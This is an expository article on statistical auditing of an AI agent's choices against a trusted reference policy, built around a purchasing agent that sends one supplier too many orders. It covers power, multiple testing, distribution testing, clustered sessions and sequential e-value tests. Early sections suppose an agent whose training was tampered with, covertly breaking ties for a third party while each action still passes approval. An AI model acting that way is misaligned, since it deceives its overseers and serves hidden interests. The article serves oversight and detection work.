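# Statistical auditing of an AI agent's choices against a reference policy

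## Why single approvals can miss a pattern

A statistical audit of an AI agent checks the agent's choices as a group. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions for its user, such as editing code or spending money. People mostly oversee agents one action at a time, with a reviewer who approves or blocks each proposed step. An auditor instead compares how often the agent picked each option with how often a trusted decision-maker would have picked it, and works out whether chance could explain the difference.

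For example, an agent might place purchase orders for a company with three suppliers, A, B and C, that all meet its rules on price, quality and delivery date for every order. A reviewer checks each order and correctly approves it. The company also has a trusted policy, such as its old purchasing software, that spreads orders evenly and so picks C for a third of them. The agent picks C for 40%. Over 300 orders, C gets about 120 instead of the roughly 100 it would get under the trusted policy, though nobody decided to give it the extra 20.

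A reviewer can't detect a lean towards supplier C from any single order. Suppose the trusted policy sends an order for printer paper to C with probability 1/3, and the agent does so with probability 0.4. An order that goes to C is then only 1.2 times as probable under the agent's policy as under the trusted one. A reviewer who had put the odds of a lean towards C at 1 to 100 should now put them at 1.2 to 100. Even if the agent does lean towards C, that alone doesn't show that it has a goal of favouring C.

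Approving orders one at a time doesn't reveal the pattern, because the reviewer checks whether each order is acceptable, and all three suppliers are. Approval rules out the bad options but leaves the choice among the good ones to the agent, so its approval rate would be 100% even if C got all 300 orders. If somebody with an interest in C had tampered with the agent's training, the agent could serve that interest just by breaking ties in C's favour a little too often. It would not need to overpay or order goods that the company didn't want, and every extra order would carry a valid approval.

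Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, state the problem generally. Let M be the measure by which people judge agents and φ some property of behaviour that they care about. If two agents get the same M but differ in φ, then M does not identify φ. Here M is the approval rate and φ is C's share of the orders. One of their scenarios is similar to the purchasing case. Two shopping assistants make the same sales, but one recommends highly rated products whether or not they suit the customer, who cannot look through everything on offer. They grant that reading a handful of the agent's action records is good practice, but caution that small samples are unreliable and readers tend to find what they expect.

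All this assumes that the reviewer pays attention, which may not be true. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, though the figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

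The clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, used to draw capsules from a box to decide which party got the preferred line on the ballot. Members of the public watched the draw in August 1984, and none of them complained at the time. The Democrats won, as they had in all but one of the 40 earlier draws. In *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey put the odds against 40 wins in 41 draws at more than 50 billion to one. (That figure is correct, since 42 of the 2^41 possible sequences are at least that favourable to the Democrats.) Nobody could have noticed the pattern by watching a single draw, because the Democrats would also win a fair draw half the time.

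### The terms, worked on the example

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard formal definition, a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. The *reference policy* is the trusted policy the agent is compared against, which here picks each supplier with probability 1/3. The *baseline* is the set of frequencies expected under the reference policy. The agent's own policy picks A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.4. In the 2026 paper, the auditor already knows the probabilities of the policy under evaluation and wants to estimate the reward it would earn. The purchasing auditor must instead infer the agent's probabilities from the *choice log*, the record of contexts, available options and options chosen.

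*Context* means everything about a situation that may rightly affect the choice, such as the item, the quantity and the deadline. For example, an agent could give supplier C one order in three, as the baseline does, but always the largest third by value. C would then collect most of the money even though the supplier counts match the baseline. An auditor cannot detect this if the log lacks order values.

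A *tilt* is a persistent excess of choices that favour one outcome, compared with the baseline. The agent's tilt towards C is 40% minus 33.3%, or 6.7 percentage points. *Drift* is a change over time in how an agent chooses in the same contexts. The same 120 orders could come from an agent that sent C 50 of the first 150 orders, as the reference policy would, and then 70 of the last 150. In that case, the auditor should look for something that changed around the midpoint, such as a software update.

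One measure of the size of a departure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Here that event is "the order goes to C", which has probability 0.4 under the agent and 0.333 under the reference policy, so the distance is 0.067. If a fair coin decides which policy places an order, someone who sees only the order can identify the policy at most 53.3% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing. The best strategy is to answer "the agent" when the order goes to C and "the reference policy" otherwise.

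The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how fast evidence builds up over many orders. It is based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Alan Turing used the logarithm of this ratio in wartime codebreaking. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalls that Turing named a unit for it, the deciban, with ten decibans equal to a factor of ten in the ratio.

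| Order goes to | Reference policy | Agent | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.9 | −0.46 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.9 | −0.46 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.40 | 1.2 | +0.79 |

Good, Turing's statistical assistant, thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. An order to C provides about that much evidence, and orders to A and B cancel most of it. The KL divergence is the average evidence per order over the agent's choices, 0.4 × ln 1.2 + 0.6 × ln 0.9, which is 0.0097 in natural units or 0.042 decibans. A hundred orders provide 4.2 decibans on average, a factor of only 2.6, while a thousand provide 42, a factor of more than 16,000.

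Those are averages, and results vary widely around them. Turing worked out that the standard deviation, in decibans, is about three times the square root of the mean, or roughly 6 for a hundred orders. So about one time in four, a hundred orders from the tilted agent will look more like the reference policy's than its own.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, here that the agent's choices follow the baseline. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a guide for American judges, illustrate the reasoning with the trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock for conspiracy to violate the Military Service Act. The court clerk had selected a panel of 350 potential jurors, of whom 102 were women. Under the null hypothesis that the panel was drawn at random from a population that was half female, the expected number of women is 175. The *p-value*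 is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a disparity at least as large as the one observed. In this case it is about 4 in 10^15.

Suppose the auditor flags the purchasing agent whenever C gets 114 or more of 300 orders. An agent that matches the baseline will reach 114 by chance about 5% of the time, which is the *false alarm rate*. The agent that picks C 40% of the time will reach it about 78% of the time, which is the audit's *power* to detect a bias of this size. With only 100 orders and a threshold of 42, the false alarm rate is about 4% and the power drops to 38%. If this smaller test raised no flag, Kaye and Stern would call the result inconclusive rather than negative, which seems right because the test misses this agent more often than it catches it. The sample-size formulas show how power grows with the number of orders.

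### Three audits of one log

Suppose the log holds 90 orders to A, 90 to B and 120 to C. An auditor with no particular suspicion can compare the whole distribution with the baseline, usually with Pearson's chi-squared test. For each supplier, the test squares the difference between observed and expected orders and divides by the expected number. The results add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Under the null hypothesis, a total of 6 or more occurs about 5% of the time. The test can detect departures in any direction, including a shift of orders from A to B that leaves C's total unchanged.

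If the auditor suspected C before opening the log, counting C's orders is enough. The reference policy would send C 120 or more orders in only about 0.9% of such logs, so the same data now look like evidence five times as strong. Part of that gain comes from counting deviations in only one direction, an advantage that Kaye and Stern regard as largely illusory. But naming the outcome in advance does help, because at the same 5% false alarm rate, the count of C's orders detects this agent 78% of the time, compared with a little under 60% for the chi-squared test. However, a test for C cannot detect a swap between A and B.

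The auditor may also search the log for anomalies that nobody named in advance, such as the agent choosing C on Fridays or B for anything that ships to Leeds. Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will produce at least one flag 64% of the time when nothing is wrong. Kaye and Stern point out that ten heads in the first ten tosses of a coin are strong evidence of bias, but that a fair coin will probably produce ten heads in a row somewhere in a few thousand tosses. They add that a diligent searcher can find some unusual pattern in almost any large dataset, even a table of random digits. Searching is still useful because it can find a goal that nobody thought of, which a test for C would miss. But its findings are only leads, and the auditor has to test each one on orders that were not used in the search.

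A company that audits many agents faces the same problem. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society on medical staff suspected of murder, mentions a Californian couple who won two lotteries in one day, at odds of one in 26 trillion by one estimate. Nobody took this as proof that the lotteries were rigged, partly because so many people play. Similarly, among a thousand agents that all match the baseline, a test with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about ten.

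### What a significant difference means

If the audit flags the purchasing agent, the auditor has learned that the null hypothesis, that the agent follows the reference policy, fits the log badly. A p-value of 0.9% does not mean there is a 0.9% probability that the agent matches the reference policy. Kaye and Stern list court opinions that make this mistake, some of them from the US Supreme Court. The difference may also be too small to matter. With a long enough log, even an agent that sends C 34% of the orders will fail the test, so the auditor has to set a *tolerance*, the largest departure the audit will accept.

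Several causes could produce all 120 orders. There may be an error, such as a price list in which C's discount never expires. The agent may also be choosing better than the old software did. Perhaps A and B deliver late in winter, and the agent uses delivery records that the old software ignored. The workload may have changed, or somebody may have tampered with the agent. If each of these explanations predicts that C gets 40% of the orders, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is exactly 1, so counting more orders doesn't change the odds between them. Only other evidence, such as the price list itself, can separate them.

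In court, a statistical pattern can suggest wrongdoing without showing who was responsible or whether there was a crime. Kaye and Stern describe a Nevada casino whose craps tables kept 6% of the money over 18 months instead of the expected 20%. The court accepted that something was wrong at the tables, but it did not accept the casino's claim that certain employees were to blame, because cheating by other people would have produced the same figures. Green and colleagues point out that suspected murders in hospitals are harder still, because investigators do not know at the outset whether there was any crime. When the nurse Jane Bolding stood trial in Maryland in 1988, an epidemiologist put the odds of so many cardiac arrests on her shifts at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed only that she was present and did not connect her to a criminal act.

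Cherep and colleagues cite C. Lloyd Morgan's principle from animal psychology, which is not to credit an animal with higher mental faculties when lower ones explain its behavior. Similarly, an auditor should check whether prices explain the purchasing agent's choices before suspecting a deliberate scheme. They also take from animal psychology the warning that failing to detect a capacity does not show its absence, so an audit that finds no pattern should not be treated as proof that none exists.

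A company can act on a difference without knowing the motive. The Supreme Court of New Jersey found no evidence of fraud in Essex County and let the 1984 draw stand. One concurring judge wrote that the record suggested a problem with the system, not with the clerk, who had not conducted all 41 draws himself. But the court also declined to attribute the run to luck. It urged the clerk to show witnesses the open capsules, remove the barrier and face the witnesses during the draw. An even simpler remedy for the purchasing company is to let a random number generator choose among acceptable suppliers, which would end the tilt even if no one found its cause.

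## How many choices a one-time audit needs

With 300 orders, the count of C's orders misses the tilted purchasing agent about one time in five and flags one faithful agent in twenty. A company that means to act on the result will probably want fewer errors of both kinds. Suppose it asks for a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power. The auditor names supplier C in advance, knows that the reference policy sends C a third of the orders, and runs the test once, after the last order. (Testing after every order would raise the false alarm rate.)

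Let p₀ be C's share under the reference policy, p₁ its share under the agent, and n the number of orders. If the orders are independent, C's count under the reference policy averages np₀, with a standard deviation of √(np₀(1−p₀)). A normal distribution exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the auditor puts the threshold that far above np₀. To catch the agent 90% of the time, the agent's own average, np₁, has to lie another 1.28 of its standard deviations above the threshold. Writing z_α and z_β for the two multipliers, the gap between the averages must satisfy

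n(p₁−p₀) = z_α√(np₀(1−p₀)) + z_β√(np₁(1−p₁))

Solving for n gives

n = (z_α√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1−p₁)))² / (p₁−p₀)²

For the purchasing agent, n is about 670 orders. The threshold is about 252 orders to C, which lies between the 223 expected under the reference policy and the 268 expected from the agent. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, applies the same formula to a manager who wants to know if a 10% defect rate has risen to 20%. At a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, the manager has to inspect 102 items. The formula approximates whole-number counts with a smooth normal curve, so the handbook also gives a correction that adds 1/(p₁−p₀) to n, which is 10 items for the manager and 15 orders for the purchasing auditor.

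| C's share rises from 33.3% to | 5% false alarms, 80% power | 1% false alarms, 90% power | 0.1% false alarms, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 670 | 980 |
| 35.3% | 3,500 | 7,300 | 10,700 |
| 34.3% | 14,000 | 29,000 | 43,000 |

Detecting a tilt half as large takes about four times as many orders, because the excess of orders grows in proportion to n while the noise grows with √n. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the same rule for benchmark scores, where detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. Lowering error rates requires comparatively few extra orders; for example, cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% increases the number needed by less than half.

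The n in the formula counts only orders where the agent had a real choice. If A and B are out of stock, an order to C carries no information about how the agent breaks ties. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models trained on their own answers, had a similar shortage of usable data. It compares two training methods by the problems that changed between solved and unsolved, and only about one in five did. Its 1,163 problems therefore yielded 233 to 255 usable events per method, when the comparison needed about 249. If one purchase in five is a real three-way choice, the auditor needs a log of about 3,350 purchases to get 670 such choices.

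Published tests of AI behaviour can fall far short of these numbers. *CogArena* (2026) runs AI agents through psychology experiments, including one on whom a self-driving car should spare. In the original study, 68% of human choices favoured people who were obeying the law. Detecting a preference of that size against a 50% baseline takes about fifty trials at 80% power, but the benchmark uses six. Its appendix notes that a null result there is weak evidence. *Phantom Gains* recommends stating the power of every null comparison. One of its own tests needed a solve rate of at least 2.4% after training on a previously unsolved problem to reach 80% power, but the highest rate any self-trained model reached on such a problem was 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

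### When the baseline comes from a sample

If the auditor has only a log of the reference policy's past orders and doesn't know its probabilities, C's share under that policy is uncertain too. With equal samples, the difference between the two shares has about twice the variance of one share, so the auditor needs about twice as many orders from each policy as when the probabilities are known. The two-sample formula gives about 1,360 from each, or 2,720 in all.

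Extra orders from the agent can partly make up for a shortage of reference orders. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a model has trained on its test questions, gives a rule for the number needed. If a test needs M observations when the baseline is known exactly, and the reference sample has n₀, the suspect sample (here, the agent's orders) must have M·n₀/(n₀−M). With M = 670, a reference log of 2,000 orders requires about 1,010 from the agent, and a log of 1,000 requires about 2,030. With 670 or fewer reference orders, no number of agent orders is enough, because the baseline alone adds at least as much uncertainty as the test can tolerate. The auditor can then generate more reference orders if the reference is old purchasing software that still runs, but not if it is a buyer who has retired.

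### Outcomes that nobody named

An auditor who searches the log for unexpected patterns needs a stricter threshold for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the false alarm rate by the number of patterns. If the auditor checks 100 patterns and allows each a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, even if the patterns overlap. The multiplier z_α rises from 2.33 to 3.72, which increases the number of orders needed from 670 to about 1,280 if each pattern has a baseline of one third and a tilt of 6.7 points.

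Testing for more patterns requires relatively few extra orders, about 1,570 in total for a thousand patterns and 2,410 for a million, because z_α grows very slowly as the threshold tightens. The log must be much longer when a pattern concerns only part of it, as many do. To find that the agent favours C on Fridays, the auditor needs 1,280 Friday orders, or about 6,400 orders in total if they are spread evenly over a five-day week.

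An auditor who only wants a list of leads can accept some false ones and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything the audit flags. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 100 patterns and a target of 10%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.001 times its position, and flags every pattern up to that point. A lone pattern needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, as it would under Bonferroni at 10%, but if twenty patterns qualify, the twentieth needs only 0.02 or less. So the procedure helps most when the agent departs from the baseline in many ways, and hardly at all when it has a single hidden preference. It also gives weaker assurance about each finding, since an auditor who flags twenty patterns at a 10% rate should expect about two of them to be false.

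Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how much this control matters when language model agents search for patterns in other models. The agents looked for patterns such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or the prompts for which an image generator favours cats of one colour. The ordinary search methods used no statistical test and reported whatever the search agent judged to be real. The researchers retested each reported pattern on 100 fresh queries and estimated false discovery rates between 0.4 and 1.

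They then spent half the queries on searching for patterns and the other half on testing the ones they found. They tested with a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Its guarantee holds however the patterns are related, including when they overlap, as patterns about Fridays and Leeds do if some Friday orders go to Leeds. The false discovery rate fell to roughly the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Some of that loss arises because the auditor has to fix the maximum number of patterns beforehand, and a higher maximum means that every pattern needs stronger evidence. Their own method, DISCO, avoids this by counting only the patterns it tests, and it made more true discoveries than the comparable methods.

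### Comparing whole distributions

The auditor can test whether the agent's distribution over all k options matches the reference policy's, instead of listing patterns. In an *identity test*, the auditor knows the reference distribution and wants to pass an agent that matches it exactly and flag any agent at total variation distance ε or more. With three suppliers, this takes few extra orders. Pearson's chi-squared test needs about 870 orders to detect the tilt towards C, compared with 670 for counting C's orders.

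For larger k, *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of choices needed as √k/ε², up to a constant factor, if the error probabilities stay fixed. Estimating the whole distribution to the same accuracy takes on the order of k/ε² choices. With 10,000 options, testing needs roughly a hundredth as many choices as estimation, so the auditor can detect that the agent's distribution differs from the reference policy before knowing which options the agent favours.

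The test can work even when most options never appear in the log, because it relies on repeated choices. Suppose the reference policy picks uniformly among k suppliers. Two of its orders go to the same supplier with probability 1/k. For any other policy, this probability is the sum of the suppliers' squared probabilities, which is greater than 1/k. At distance ε from uniform, it is at least (1+4ε²)/k. The auditor counts the pairs of orders that share a supplier and flags the agent if there are too many.

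A log of n orders contains about n²/2 pairs, so a tilted agent produces at least 2n²ε²/k extra collisions. Under the reference policy, chance variation in the count is about n/√(2k), so the extra collisions stand out once n is a modest multiple of √k/ε². This was the original test for uniformity, but for years the best proof of its performance required n to grow as √k/ε⁴. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, used a tighter bound on the variance to show that √k/ε² is enough, up to a constant factor.

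No test can do much better, because the evidence comes from repeated choices, and a small sample is unlikely to contain any, just as a small party is unlikely to include two people with the same birthday. Suppose an agent secretly ignores a random half of 10,000 suppliers. In 50 orders, the reference policy picks 50 different suppliers about 88% of the time, and this agent does so about 78% of the time. When no supplier repeats, the auditor can't tell the two policies apart from the list of names without knowing which half the agent ignores.

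If the reference policy isn't uniform, the auditor can make it uniform by relabeling the orders. Suppose the policy gives A 50% of the orders, B 30% and C 20%. The auditor labels each order at random, choosing from five labels for A, three others for B and two more for C. Under the reference policy all ten labels are equally likely, and a tilt in the orders becomes a tilt of the same size in the labels. The proof of the general result uses a reduction of this kind, which increases the number of choices needed by a constant factor.

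Those constant factors can be very large. For 1,000 options and a distance of 0.1, the 2016 proof guarantees that the collision test works with 2.5 million choices. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a much sharper approximation of how many choices the best possible test needs. In terms of total variation distance ε, it is n ≥ (z_α+z_β)√(2k)/(4ε²), or about 4,000 choices at a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power. Nearly all of the difference comes from slack in the proof. The formula is an approximation for large k, and *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* found its own textbook normal formula miscalibrated at the recommended sample sizes. An auditor would do well to simulate the test on invented logs before relying on either formula.

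The auditor can reduce k by grouping options, for instance by sorting 1,000 suppliers into 20 regions. Kipnis studies the equivalent choice in checking a forecaster's probabilities and finds that too many groups leave too few observations in each, while too few groups let departures in opposite directions cancel within a group. An audit by region would therefore pass an agent that moved all of one region's orders to a single favoured supplier. His rule is to use the finest grouping that still gives the desired power, which is 303 groups in his example with 5,000 observations and a departure that rises and falls fifty times across the range.

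*Closeness testing* is for an auditor who has samples from both policies but knows neither distribution. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) prove in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* that this takes on the order of max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²) samples. For each option, their test compares X, its count in the agent's log, with Y, its count in the reference log. If the policies match, the X+Y choices of that option divide between the logs like fair coin flips, so (X−Y)² equals X+Y on average. The test adds up ((X−Y)²−X−Y)/(X+Y) over all options and flags a total well above zero.

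The k^(2/3) term appears because repeats are harder to interpret without a known baseline. A supplier that appears twice in the agent's log may be one that both policies choose often. But this term dominates only when ε is larger than about k^(−1/4), which is 0.18 for 1,000 options. For smaller values of ε, which are probably the ones that concern an auditor, an unknown baseline increases the number of choices needed by only a constant factor. If the reference policy is easy to sample, extra samples from it can reduce the number needed from the agent. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that about k extra reference samples bring that number down to the same order as with a known baseline.

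All of these tests take exact equality with the baseline as the null hypothesis. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, call this unrealistic because nobody knows a reference distribution perfectly. A *tolerant* test must pass any agent within distance ε₁ of the baseline and flag any agent beyond ε₂. For a single named outcome, this roughly doubles the sample. If the company tolerates a two-point tilt towards C, the auditor tests against a share of 35.3% instead of 33.3% and needs about 1,390 orders instead of 670. For a whole distribution over k possible outcomes, when ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of choices needed rises from order √k to order k/log k, which is almost as many as estimating the distribution takes.

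Collisions no longer suffice. For example, with 10,000 suppliers, an agent that gives one supplier an extra 1% of the orders doubles the collision probability, and so does an agent that never uses half of the suppliers. The company may well tolerate the first but not the second. The auditor could tell these two agents apart by looking at the most popular supplier, but Canonne and colleagues construct subtler families of distributions, some close to the baseline and others far from it, that resemble each other in so many ways that small samples can't separate them. They also show that a test can tolerate some distance from the baseline without increasing the order of the sample size. Ignoring constants, a test over 1,000 options that flags distances of 0.1 can accept distances up to about 0.02 without such an increase.

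Knowing how an agent's choices might differ from the reference can greatly reduce the number of samples a test needs, but requiring the test to tolerate small differences may cancel that reduction. *Identity testing under label mismatch* (Canonne and Wimmer, 2021) considers an unknown distribution with the same probabilities as the reference, except that some may be attached to the wrong options, as if the agent had swapped some suppliers' places in the ranking. Detecting such a swap takes only on the order of log² k samples, but a test that must tolerate small mismatches again needs nearly k.

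### Choices made in the same session

The 670 orders have to be independent, which is doubtful for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent usually works in sessions where it can see its earlier actions, and it may keep using the supplier it used first. *CogArena* measured this kind of dependence in agents that operate a web browser. The correlation exceeded 0.3 in 23.5% of its tests on proportions and was 0.75 or more in a tenth of them. For an agent that acted at random, it exceeded 0.3 in 1.6% of the tests.

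The usual measure is the intraclass correlation ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance due to differences between clusters, here sessions. If each session contains m choices, each choice is correlated with m−1 others, which multiplies the variance of C's count by 1+(m−1)ρ compared with independent choices. This factor is called the *design effect*. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the correction in the 1960s for polls that interview several people in one neighbourhood.

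With 20 orders per session and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the audit needs about 1,940 orders from 97 sessions. An auditor who ignored the design effect and used 670 orders with the usual threshold would flag a faithful agent about 9% of the time instead of 1%. If the agent chose one supplier at random per session and used it for every order, the false alarm rate would be about 30%.

Adding sessions helps more than lengthening them. With five orders per session, the design effect is only 1.4, and 940 orders from 188 sessions would be enough. A session of any length provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent choices, which is 10 in this example. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found much stronger correlations when language models rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information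 as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models on 225 short scenarios, avoids the problem by treating each scenario as one observation. Counting every repeated run as independent would have raised the sample to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Even a very small correlation matters when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and one pair's was 31.5. An agent that keeps its memory between orders is an extreme case, because its whole log may be a single cluster. According to a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a single cluster, however large, cannot provide the equivalent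 of n independent observations once the correlation ρ reaches 1/n. For 670 orders that limit is 0.0015. If the correlation is that high, the auditor would have to restart the agent or run several copies.

The design effect is approximate, and the auditor has to estimate ρ from a pilot log or guess it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, recommends simulation instead. The auditor writes a statistical model in which each session has its own tendency to favor certain options, generates many artificial logs from it, and counts how often the planned test succeeds. The paper cites a NIST report that recommends the same approach for AI benchmarks.

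### Agents that move between states

Each step can also depend on the one before. The purchasing agent might switch between routine ordering, chasing late deliveries and replacing a failed supplier, with different habits in each. A *Markov chain* is a simple model of this, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The auditor wants to know from one long run whether the agent's transition probabilities match those of a reference chain.

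Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, reduce this to ordinary identity tests, one for each state. The auditor first calculates how often the reference chain visits each state in the long run, and rejects the agent if its visits to any state differ from the expected number by more than half that number. Then, for each state, the auditor collects the steps that immediately followed a visit. If the Markov model holds, these steps are independent draws from the same distribution, so an identity test can be applied to them. The agent passes only if it passes the test for every state.

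For d states, the run has to be about (1/π\*)·max(√d/ε², t) steps long, up to logarithmic factors. π\* is the long-run share of time that the reference chain spends in its rarest state, and t is its mixing time, roughly the number of steps before its starting state stops mattering. The formula includes 1/π\* because ε is the distance in the state where the agent departs most from the reference, which could be the rarest state. If the agent favours C only when a supplier has failed, and this happens in 1% of steps, the auditor needs about 67,000 steps to see 670 such choices. If the company can set up supplier failures in a test environment, 670 trials would be enough.

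*Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) was the first paper to study the problem in this form. It uses a distance that depends on how quickly whole runs of the two chains become distinguishable. The paper gives an example where they never do. A chain has two groups of states with no route between them, and it differs from the reference in only one group. If the run starts in the other group, even an infinitely long log won't reveal the difference. Similarly, a log of purchases from a year without supplier failures can't show how the agent behaves when a supplier fails.

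Later work relaxed the earlier requirement that the chains be symmetric, and *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a test that the auditor can apply as the run grows. These results all assume a manageable number of states. But a language-model agent can respond to anything in its history, and if the state is the entire history, no state ever occurs twice. The auditor therefore has to summarise the history, perhaps by the kind of task and the last supplier used, and the quality of the test depends on how well that summary captures what influences the agent's choices.

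### One choice per context

The agent may also order toner one time and a forklift the next, and the right probabilities may differ for each purchase. Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, study what the auditor can learn about the agent's average distribution over such contexts. With only one choice from each context, the number of choices needed grows in proportion to k rather than √k.

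Their proof compares two agents. In an example with 1,000 suppliers and 500 products, each product has its own two suppliers. One agent picks between the two at random, so its orders average out to a uniform distribution over all 1,000 suppliers. The other agent always picks the same one, so it never uses half of the suppliers. If each agent orders every product once, each log lists 500 different suppliers, once each, and an auditor who doesn't know how the suppliers are paired cannot tell the agents apart.

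A second order for each product distinguishes the two agents, because the fixed agent always repeats its supplier and the random one repeats it only half the time. In general, Garg and colleagues show that two choices from each context bring the requirement back to about √k/ε² unless ε is very small. The log must record which choices came from the same context, because they also prove that for some sample sizes proportional to k, no test that pools the choices without this information can succeed. An auditor who can rerun the agent should therefore present each situation at least twice, from a fresh start each time.

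A count of orders to one named supplier doesn't have this problem. If the orders are independent but C's expected share varies by product, C's total varies less than it would with a constant share of the same average. The threshold for 670 orders is therefore still safe, provided the auditor uses the right average for the products actually ordered. That average changes with the mix of products.

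## Checking a growing log without constant false alarms

The sample sizes above assume that the auditor tests once, after the last order. But an agent that buys supplies every day has no last order, and the company will want to know about a tilt in time to act on it. The auditor therefore has to test the log repeatedly as it grows, and ordinary tests raise too many false alarms when used this way.

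Suppose the auditor runs a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate after every 100 orders and flags the agent at the first significant result. If the agent matches the baseline, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% by the fifth check, 25% by the twentieth and 32% by the fiftieth. The risk is lower than it would be with independent tests, because these checks share most of their orders and so tend to give the same result, but it keeps growing. Each time the log doubles, half of it is new, so C's count has another chance to cross the threshold. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability one.

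An auditor who plans exactly 20 checks can use the Bonferroni correction and test at 0.25% each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The correction loses power because it doesn't account for the overlap between checks, and its guarantee doesn't cover a twenty-first check.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a better method in 1945. The auditor keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.2 for each order to C and by 0.9 for each order to A or B. The auditor flags the agent if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, clears it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next order.

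For a false alarm rate α and a probability β of missing the tilted agent, the thresholds are approximately (1−β)/α and β/(1−α). With α = 1% and β = 10%, they are 90 and 0.101. A log that ends at 90 is 90 times as probable under the tilted agent as under the reference policy. About 90% of the tilted agent's logs end there, so about 1% of the reference policy's logs do too.

On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by the KL divergence, 0.0097 per order, if the agent is tilted, and falls by 0.0095 per order if it follows the reference policy. The expected length of the audit is the logarithm's average final value divided by its average step. This is about 390 orders for the tilted agent and 235 for the faithful one, compared with 670 for the single test. The audits are shorter on average because clear cases end early. If C's true share is 36.6%, the logarithm has no trend, and audits take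 about 540 orders on average, but more than a quarter of them run past 670.

A cleared agent may start to favour C the next day, so a company that wants continuing protection has to remove the lower threshold and keep counting.

### The score as a bet

Without a lower threshold, the running ratio is an *e-process*, a running score of evidence against the null hypothesis. Its false alarm guarantee holds however often the auditor checks it. Formally, an e-process is never negative, and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the auditor decides to stop.

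It helps to think of the score as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and stakes all of it on every order, at odds that would be fair if the agent followed the reference policy. An order to C turns each dollar into $1.20, and any other order turns it into 90 cents. Under the reference policy the average payoff is

(1/3) × 1.2 + (2/3) × 0.9 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The alarm sounds if the gambler ever has $100.

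If the agent matches the baseline, the probability that the gambler's $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1/100, no matter how long the log gets. This is Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. To see why it holds, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $100. In a fair game, the money at the end still averages at most $1. If more than 1% of gamblers reached $100, they alone would push the average above $1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as an extension of Markov's inequality, which follows from the same argument applied at a single moment.

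The alarm is raised when the logarithm of the score reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. If C's true share is 40%, the logarithm grows by about 0.0097 per order on average, so the alarm takes about 470 orders on average. Half of the alarms come within about 400 orders, but one in ten takes more than about 900.

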